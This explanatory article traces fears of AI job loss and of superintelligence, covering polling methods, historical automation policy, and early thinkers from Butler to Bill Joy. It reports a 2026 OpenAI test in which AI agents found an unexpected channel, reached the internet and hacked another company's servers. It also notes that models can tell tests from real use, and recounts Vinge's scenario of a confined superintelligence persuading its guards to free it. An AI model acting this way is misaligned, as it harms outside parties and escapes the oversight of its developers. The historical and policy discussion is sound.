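# Fear of AI taking jobs and of AI outsmarting humans, before and after ChatGPT

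## What are the two fears, and how can we tell whether they shaped policy?

The two main fears about artificial intelligence (AI) are that machines will take people's work and that they will become cleverer than people and escape their control. Both fears are older than the computer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about artificial labourers who eventually revolt. Both fears reached a far wider public after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and governments have since adopted many laws on AI. This timing does not prove that fear produced the laws, because governments regulate technology for many reasons, and a law passed after a scare may have been in preparation for years.

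### Losing work and losing control

A supermarket that installs self-service tills needs fewer cashiers, because the tills read barcodes, add up prices and take payment. The tills understand nothing, but they can replace cashiers if they do these tasks cheaply enough. Economists call the loss of jobs to machines or software technological unemployment. John Maynard Keynes, who made the phrase popular in the 1930s, thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Economists still disagree about whether that is true of AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

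An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates the other fear. It involved AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. During a test, the agents found an unexpected way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. The incident was troubling because the software kept doing things its makers had not intended, not because it threatened anyone's job.

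The extreme form of that worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The OpenAI incident falls short of this because it ended. In February 2026, some months before the incident, the report judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act defines loss of control to cover a different range of outcomes, so two officials who use the term may not mean quite the same thing.

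When people imagine an AI escaping, they usually imagine a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. The definition also varies by author. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) requires only that the system match the best humans across important domains.

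Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Losing control of a superintelligence is one possible cause. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* groups existential and catastrophic risks together as those with "widespread, severe and difficult-to-reverse" consequences. That standard is much looser, because humanity could recover from a disaster that is merely difficult to reverse. A law against catastrophic risk is therefore not necessarily intended to prevent extinction.

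The two fears are separate because either could come true without the other. A self-service till can replace a cashier without being smarter than a human, and a superintelligence could be dangerous even if everyone had a job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates them, listing loss of control under malfunctions and effects on jobs under systemic risks. There is some overlap, because a machine that outperformed the best humans at practically every mental task could presumably do most office work. Someone who expects superintelligence therefore has grounds for both fears, but expecting AI to take jobs is not in itself a reason to fear superintelligence. The remedies also differ, since retraining and unemployment benefits don't keep an AI system under control, and safety tests before release don't help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

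### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given passage. The model it came from had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). The company then trained that model further on conversations people wrote and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it replied to questions and followed instructions. ChatGPT stood out to the public because anyone could use it for free, by typing ordinary sentences and asking follow-up questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. By March, 14% of American adults had tried it. The release therefore changed how many people had used a capable AI system more than it changed what AI could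 do.

### How pollsters measure fear

Any claim that fear rose after ChatGPT rests on surveys, which vary widely in quality. The main division is between probability samples, which pollsters draw at random from the population, and opt-in panels, which anyone may join, often for a reward. A typical American probability panel starts with a random draw of home addresses or telephone numbers, but only that first step is random, because people can decline to join.

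*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives an idea of how much this matters. Pew compared three samples of each kind with reliable figures, mostly from government sources, on 28 subjects such as voting, health and work. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points in either direction, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples put the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week 12 points too low, and the share who had received unemployment compensation 10 points too high. A pollster who uses such a sample to study fear of losing one's job therefore starts with too few people in work. Probability panels also make errors. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who take part in civic life are also more willing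 to join a panel.

The errors can be much larger for opinions that few people hold. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed with the claim that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its probability panel, and only 3% of that age group agreed. The opt-in result, from a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, went viral before Pew published its own, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked*. This gap is a reason for caution when an opt-in poll finds that a surprising share of the public expects the end of humanity. Roser excludes opt-in polls from a comparison of five American surveys.

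AI has recently created another problem for online surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that fills in online questionnaires automatically, and argued that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints the abstract. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the case and treat distinct risks as one. They disclosed that one of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies online respondents, and that another used to advise it. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters least for telephone polls and panels that recruit by post, because a program cannot easily enrol itself in those. A human member could still pass the questions to a chatbot.

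Even with a perfect sample, poll results depend on how the question is worded, particularly on whether respondents may choose a middle answer. Pew asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer, according to Roser. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows a similar pattern. When the center asked in February and March about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, 42% of respondents expected a negative impact, 17% expected a positive one, and 32% chose "equal".

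In a March 2026 telephone poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about concern and excitement in two separate questions. It found that 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents must have been both. Pew's survey offers such people a middle answer. Because the two polls offered different answers, their results are not evidence that worry fell from 80% to 52% between March and June. A trend is only trustworthy when it comes from one question asked repeatedly in nearly the same words.

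### Worry when asked, and worry unprompted

All of these figures measure stated worry, which is what people report once a pollster has raised the subject. Salience, by contrast, is how prominent an issue is in people's minds without prompting. The gap between the two is very large for AI. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned, as Roser reports. That same month, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, and 1% gave an answer about the advance of computers or technology, according to *Most Important Problem*.

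Other surveys fall in between, depending on how much prompting respondents get. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 asked which issues were among the most important for people's vote, and 35% included AI, against 85% for the economy and 69% for health care, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). People could choose as many issues as they liked, so they could include AI without leaving out anything else. The figure was much lower in a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. The title is unfair to these voters, since a person can care about extinction and still worry more about the rent. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues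 (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, let voters name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. An economic issue was named by 29%, and AI was not among the topics that reached 4%.

Open questions probably understate the fear for jobs. Pollsters sort the answers into categories afterwards, so a voter who says "unemployment" because a chatbot has taken over her work will be counted under the economy. The same problem affects Gallup's question to people in 107 countries, reported in Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The economy came first, at a median of 23%, followed by work, politics and safety, at less than half that. Some people who named work may have been thinking of machines, but we can't tell from the category. Fear of superintelligence would not be absorbed into a broader category in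 this way, so its low salience is more likely to be real.

Salience is arguably the more important measure for studying policy. A politician who wants votes has little to gain from an issue that hardly anyone brings up, however worried people say they are when asked. In the Pew survey by Daniller and colleagues, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so neither party had become the public's clear choice on the issue by the summer of 2026. If fear did shape the laws, it may have been the fear of ministers, officials and the experts who advise them rather than that of voters.

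### Three tests of motive

How, then, can one tell whether a fear produced a particular law? Three questions help.

One test is whether lawmakers wrote a provision after the fear rose, since a cause has to come before its effect. Each provision has to be dated separately, because a long law may contain articles from very different years. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. Provisions in that draft cannot be a reaction to ChatGPT, though an article that negotiators added in 2023 might be. The timing test is better at ruling out explanations than at establishing them, because much else happened after November 2022.

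*Do the law's text or its sponsors name the fear?* Preambles, explanatory notes and speeches in parliament usually give reasons, and a sponsor who speaks of extinction or mass unemployment has at least put the fear on record. But politicians may invoke a popular fear to sell a bill they want for other reasons, or keep quiet about an unpopular fear that motivates them, so it helps to compare what they say with what the bill requires. If a sponsor warns of loss of control and the bill obliges companies to test whether a model resists being switched off, the requirement matches the fear. If the same speech introduces a bill about labels on AI-generated pictures, the fear didn't shape what the bill requires.

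*Does another motive explain the provision as well?* Other common motives are privacy, national security and industrial policy. One test is whether lawmakers would have written the same provision if nobody had held the fear. A rule on how chatbots handle personal data would probably look the same if nobody talked about superintelligence. A duty to notify the government before training a very large model is harder to attribute, because an official might support it for fear of losing control of the model or for fear that a foreign army will get it. In such cases the details may show the motive, for example whether companies must report on the model's behaviour or on their foreign customers.

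If a provision passes all three tests, that is strong evidence, though not proof, that fear was a cause. If another motive fits equally well, we can say only that fear may have contributed. We also need to look at countries where people were just as afraid but no law followed, because if we count only the laws that exist, fear will always seem to lead to legislation.

### Timeline

- 1930: John Maynard Keynes writes of "technological unemployment".
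- 1964: The United States sets up a national commission on automation and employment.
- 1965: The mathematician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion".
- 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Hundreds of AI researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
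- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- Summer 2026: AI agents in a test at OpenAI hack into another company's servers.

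## How did governments respond to earlier fears that machines would take jobs?

Governments have usually responded to fears that machines would take jobs by helping or policing the workers, and have rarely restricted the machines. Elizabeth I was an early exception, if a well-known story is true. In 1589 the clergyman William Lee showed her a frame that knitted stockings, and she refused him a patent because it might put knitters out of work. The frame spread anyway, and two centuries later it was the first machine the Luddites smashed.

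### The Luddites and the weavers

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and about 1817 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread in 1812 to the wool and cotton districts of Yorkshire and Lancashire. The Nottinghamshire men made their living on knitting machines called frames, though "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reprints a letter of February 1812 in which a magistrate explained their grievance. In many places a fifth of the knitters had no work, so some hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, offered lower rates and undersold those who paid the old ones. The men mainly broke the frames of hosiers who underpaid, along with wider frames that did the work faster. They seldom touched other property,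 and after one raid they returned some cloths that one of them had taken.

Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, follows the historian Eric Hobsbawm in treating many such attacks as a way of bargaining. Workers broke their employer's frames to pressure him to raise pay. In Yorkshire, however, workers wanted to get rid of the machines.

Parliament had already rejected a bill in 1808 to guarantee weavers a minimum wage. The government now sent in about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, and in 1812 it introduced a bill for the "more exemplary punishment" of frame-breakers. According to Hansard, the published record of debates, a member of the Commons named Hutchinson doubted that the bill would stop the attacks. Lord Byron opposed it in his first speech in the Lords. The bill passed, and machine-breaking became a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities executed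 17 men at York, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The main wave of attacks had subsided by then, partly because trade had improved. Ministers had wanted the law because they feared riots during the war with France, not because they feared unemployment.

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) studied the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth, mostly at home. Machines at first made them prosperous, because mechanised spinning produced cheap yarn that somebody had to weave. After the power loom arrived, a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a drop of more than half after adjusting for inflation. Over the same years the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, so a count of jobs would not have revealed the harm. The weavers had few other jobs to go to, so they worked longer hours for less pay.

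The power loom can't have been the only cause of the fall in handloom weaving rates, which began around 1800. Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820. Weaving was also easy to learn and had drawn in thousands of people, including former spinners, and the war disrupted trade. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the fall mostly to mechanisation, but their own figures suggest that other causes contributed.

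The weavers' troubles may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had been wrong. Stone Center (2026), a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the reversal to the collapse of weavers' wages. Acemoglu and Johnson say this is only likely, since nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind.

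Ricardo used an example in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to show how machines could harm workers. A capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his men produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of the men build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages, and he must dismiss more than half of his workers. His profit stays the same, so he has no reason to object. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

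The result holds only if the capitalist pays for the machine with money that would otherwise have gone on wages. Ricardo conceded that, in practice, inventions arrive gradually and new savings pay for most of them. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because owners would then move their capital abroad, where it would create no jobs in Britain.

### Keynes and the Depression

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, as the Great Depression was beginning. He argued that technological unemployment arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. But he predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times as rich and might work 15 hours a week.

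Americans in the 1930s worried about losing jobs to tractors, assembly lines and dial telephones, which connected calls without an operator. By 1933 about a quarter of the labour force was out of work. Many people blamed machines, but the collapse in spending is a much better explanation, since machines had not suddenly improved in 1929.

One proposed remedy was to share out the remaining work. The Senate voted for a 30-hour week in April 1933, but President Franklin Roosevelt did not back the bill and it never became law. His government instead hired millions of people for public works, and a 1938 law phased in a standard 40-hour week. A federal study towards the end of the debate broadly concluded that machines had displaced particular workers but were not causing lasting unemployment. There was little chance to test that conclusion in peacetime, because the Second World War created so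 much demand for labour that American unemployment was below 2% by 1944.

### The American automation debate

The fear returned when computers arrived. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, recounts that American unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and that many experts blamed automation. *Time* magazine cited one who ranked automation as the nation's second most important problem, after peace. On 25 May 1961, in the same speech that called for a moon landing, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers, particularly in areas where technology had caused chronic unemployment. Congress passed a retraining law the next year.

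Some people thought that retraining was hopeless. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum signed by the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, among others. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that most people can buy things only because they earn wages. A durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the annual wage of the worker it replaced, so firms would keep replacing people, who could then no longer afford what the machines produced. Officially, 4 million people were unemployed, but the committee estimated that over 8 million wanted work, because many had given up looking. It called on the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether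 they worked or not.

The White House replied politely two weeks later, saying that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. So the memorandum did not cause the commission, though a similar fear lay behind both. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public. According to The New York Review of Books, the commission's job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its chairman, Howard Bowen, agreed that this fear was perhaps the main reason it existed. By the tests set out earlier, the law that created the commission is a clear case of fear leading to government action, although the action was a study.

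Johnson signed that law in August 1964. The 14 members of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress included union leaders, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that machines were making jobs obsolete. Its argument was mostly arithmetic. If each worker produces 3% more every year and the labour force grows by 1.5%, the economy must grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady, or by slightly less if people work shorter hours. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

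Technical progress had sped up. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year before 1947 and 3.2% a year since. The commission summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It thought that the government could match the faster growth by keeping up demand, for example through tax cuts.

Unemployment fell while computers were spreading, which is strong evidence against the Triple Revolution committee's warning. But spending on the Vietnam War was pushing unemployment down further, and the commission looked only ten years ahead, so it did not rule out a later crisis. The commission also did not think that displaced workers would be fine. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and Bowen called the depressed mining region of Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope".

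Its recommendations were surprisingly close to the committee's. It wanted the government to employ people who could not find work and to guarantee families a minimum income. By the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment was down to 3.8% and the problem no longer seemed urgent. Congress never created a general minimum income. The nearest attempt, President Richard Nixon's plan for families with children, passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate.

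### The microchip in Britain and France

The next scare was mainly European. By the late 1970s the microprocessor, which puts the central parts of a computer on a single chip, was cheap enough to go into office equipment, so clerks and typists had reason to worry as well as factory workers. A 1978 BBC documentary, *Now the Chips Are Down*, brought the subject to a wide British audience. Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, of a white-collar trade union, warned of mass unemployment in *The Collapse of Work* (1979). In France, Simon Nora and Alain Minc reported to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that banks and insurers might need up to 30% fewer staff within ten years.

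The British and French governments both decided that falling behind was the greater danger. Britain subsidised firms that wanted to use microprocessors and put public money into a new chipmaker, Inmos. France built Minitel, a network of terminals in people's homes. The desire to strengthen domestic industry explains these measures at least as well as fear for jobs does. The two motives were hard to separate, because a country that didn't use chips could expect to lose jobs to countries that did. Ricardo had made much the same point about machinery in 1821.

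Unemployment then rose steeply. In Britain it went from about 5% in 1979 to nearly 12% in 1984, and in France it roughly doubled over a slightly longer period. The pessimists had correctly predicted high unemployment but had probably misjudged its cause. Economists mostly blame the oil shock of 1979, high interest rates and the decline of older industries. Britain's heaviest job losses were in manufacturing, where a strong pound made exports expensive, rather than in office work, which had worried people most. France also cut the legal working week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982, partly in the hope of spreading the work among more people.

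### 47% or 9%?

Fear of automation revived in 2013, largely because of an estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimate came from *The Future of Employment*, a paper by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. They estimated only what would be technically possible, not how many jobs firms would actually automate or how many new ones would appear. Newspapers often presented the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

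Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations from a government database of the skills and activities each job involves. With other machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each as automatable or not, based on whether computers could do all of its tasks given enough data. They also chose nine traits that are hard for machines to match, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. An algorithm learned from the 70 examples how these traits related to the labels, then estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk and counted the people working in them. The result therefore depends on 70 human judgements and on the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same job.

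Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn dropped that assumption in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They estimated each worker's risk from survey answers about what that person did at work. With the same 70% threshold, they found only 9% of American jobs at high risk. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but about three quarters of those clerks worked in teams or dealt with people face to face, both of which are hard to automate.

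A hypothetical town with 100 clerks and 100 nurses shows how the two methods differ. Each worker has a score for the share of their job that a machine could do, which simplifies what both papers measured. The clerks' scores average 72%, and the nurses' average 40%.

| Workers | Number | Own score | High risk, by occupation's average | High risk, by own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who only enter data | 20 | 96% | 20 | 20 |
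| Clerks who also see customers | 80 | 66% | 80 | 0 |
| Nurses who mostly keep records | 10 | 85% | 0 | 10 |
| Nurses who look after patients | 90 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole town | 200 | 56% | 100 (50%) | 30 (15%) |

Machines could do 56% of the town's work under either method. The headline figure drops from 50% to 15% mainly because 80 clerks fall just below the threshold when scored individually. Work can therefore change a great deal even when the headline figure is low. In a later OECD study, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk and another 32% were likely to change substantially.

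### The White House papers and the robot tax

President Barack Obama's White House published two papers on AI in 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a general survey from October, called for a second paper on jobs. That paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, followed in December. It cited both the 47% and 9% estimates of the share of jobs at risk without choosing between them, and estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. It recommended education, retraining and stronger unemployment insurance, all familiar ideas in 1966, as well as investment in AI. In March 2017, President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that large job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away.

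Others wanted to tax the machines. An employer who replaces a worker with a robot stops paying payroll taxes on that worker's wages, so the state loses revenue just when it may need money for retraining. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in February 2017 that a robot that does a factory worker's job should be taxed at a similar level. Critics, including former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers, asked why robots should be taxed differently from other labour-saving technology. The distinction is hard to draw, since a supermarket's self-service till does a cashier's work but few people would call it a robot.

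The European Parliament held the most prominent official debate. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robotics that raised the possibility of a robot tax and a basic income for everyone. It also touched on machines surpassing human intelligence. The Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123 on 16 February 2017, but it rejected the tax and instead asked the European Commission to monitor job trends. South Korea came closer to a robot tax that year, when its government proposed reducing a tax break for firms that invest in automation. Some newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though the proposal included no new tax.

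While politicians debated how to respond, American unemployment fell to 3.5% at the end of 2019, about the lowest for 50 years. This made it hard to win support for a robot tax. Frey and Osborne could still have been right, because the "decade or two" they had given was not yet over.

### The lump of labour fallacy

Economists usually object that all of these fears rest on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. They first used the phrase in the 1890s against plans to create jobs by shortening working hours, like the later ones that the Senate voted for in 1933 and France tried in 1982. The amount of work is not fixed, because a machine that cuts costs usually lowers prices too. Customers then buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else, and somebody has to produce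 it. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and most of the people no longer needed on farms found other work.

People were already making this argument in the Luddites' time. A handbill printed in Manchester in March 1812, signed "An Old Weaver" and now in the National Archives, promised that cheapness in one trade "gives employment to all". This had been true of spinning, because weaving took in the spinners whom machines displaced, but the weavers had no similar trade to move into. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the economy were largely flat until the 1820s and probably began to rise in the 1830s. They find that workers shared widely in the new prosperity only after about 1850, when a weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been 74.

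One can therefore fear machines without believing in a fixed lump of labour. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that pay and hiring depend on how much *one more* worker would add to output. If machines already do most of the work, an extra worker can add very little, even while output per worker is rising fast. Demand for labour recovers when other industries expand or when new tasks appear that only people can do. Even then, workers may not gain much unless they can bargain. In 1812 most British workers had neither a vote nor a legal right to bargain collectively.

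A more radical reply is that AI could take the new tasks as well. A weaver's son could become a railway clerk because looms could not write letters. If an AI system could learn each new task as cheaply and quickly as a person, the amount of work could grow indefinitely without creating jobs. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that in the extreme case, where machinery could do all the work that people did, there would be "no demand for labor".

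Conversable Economist cautions against such claims, because people also thought the 1960s were unlike anything before. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of imminent collapse, but a weaker reason to think that AI will follow the same course, since the earlier machines could each do only a narrow range of tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that AI may replace many workers and make the remaining jobs worse, without assuming that it will be able to do everything. They think the outcome depends partly on whether companies use it to automate existing work or to create new tasks for people.

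## Who warned before ChatGPT that machines might outsmart people, and did governments listen?

More than a century before ChatGPT, scientists and writers began warning that machines might outsmart people and take control. Governments took little notice until about 2016, and then mostly replied that the danger was too remote to affect policy. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no government had put a binding limit on AI to guard against superintelligence.

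### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machines in a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines* argued that machines evolve too, with people's needs taking the place of natural selection. Watches, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines were improving far faster than animals, and inventors kept making them better at regulating themselves. Butler thought this ability would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humans. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would probably live comfortably, because the machines would need them to make repairs and build new machines.

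Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He added that if people found this impossible, they were already slaves. Unlike the Luddites, who had broken textile machines to protect their wages, he proposed this to protect the human species. He was at least half joking, and he reused the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Alan Turing, who worked out much of the theory behind the modern computer, raised the subject in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), in which he cited *Erewhon*. He supposed that a machine could learn from experience. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also expected opposition from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs. In another talk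 that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even if that worked, he thought, people would "feel greatly humbled". He did not explain how machines cleverer than people would come to rule them, and he did not call for any action.

### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a more practical reason to worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started with a program that played checkers. It used a record of its past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, favoring the weights that went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought such programs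 had disproved the common claim that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

He then argued that people might fail to correct a machine even if they had the power to do so. A driver who sees a wall too late hits it even if the brakes work, and the operator of a very fast machine may likewise not find out in time that it needs switching off. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. A machine trained on war games could do much worse. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points but sacrifice the nation. Wiener therefore wanted people to make certain that the purpose they gave a machine was the one "which we really desire".

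Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program Wiener had in mind, published a rebuttal. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts his argument that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will of its own. But Wiener had not assumed that it did. In Wiener's example, the factory ruins its owner precisely because it carries out his instructions. Samuel could have replied more effectively that in 1960 a factory owner had plenty of time to turn the machine off.

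Wiener also feared that machines would take jobs. In a 1949 article that *The New York Times* asked for but did not print, he predicted factories with almost no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, supplied the argument that later writers have relied on most. He had published a version by 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, but the best-known one is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

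1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

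The first three steps are hard to dispute, because they follow almost entirely from the definition. The fourth depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. A machine might need a year to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. If the next design is no harder, it will take six months, the one after that will take three, and all the later ones will be finished within two years of the start, which is an explosion. If each design is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes a year, and progress is fast but steady. If each is four times as hard, the second generation takes two years and the third takes four, so progress slows down. Good gave no evidence about which of these is right.

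Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the danger is that this condition might not hold, yet his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The writer James Barrat later found a 1998 note in which Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from keeping the machines in check.

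Good had also made one of the first proposals for governing superintelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He expected it to design robots that would put people out of work, and then to suggest policies for dealing with the unemployment. He guessed that it would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he would say only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the end of the century, but none was built by either date.

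### Vinge, Joy and a clause in an American law

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that governments could do anything about machines outsmarting people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered two ways of controlling it. One was to confine it, with little access to the outside world. But if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have nearly two years for each minute of their time to devise advice that sounded helpful and would set it free. The other was to build in strict rules. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build the unsafe version.

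He dismissed legislation for the same reason. He wrote that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it, because a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. The history of biological weapons partly supports him. Most countries agreed in the 1970s to give them up, so fear can produce a ban on something with military value, but the Soviet Union secretly went on making them.

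Bill Joy reached a much larger audience with an article in the magazine *Wired*. He was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) as technologies that could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a single accident with a robot or microbe that reproduces can get out of control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, while the new technologies might require only knowledge. Joy thought that computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot could exist by 2030. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

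Joy also quoted a scenario in which people gradually lose control. They hand over more and more decisions because machines decide better, until society is so complicated that switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". He had found this scenario in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was shaken to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that the new technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

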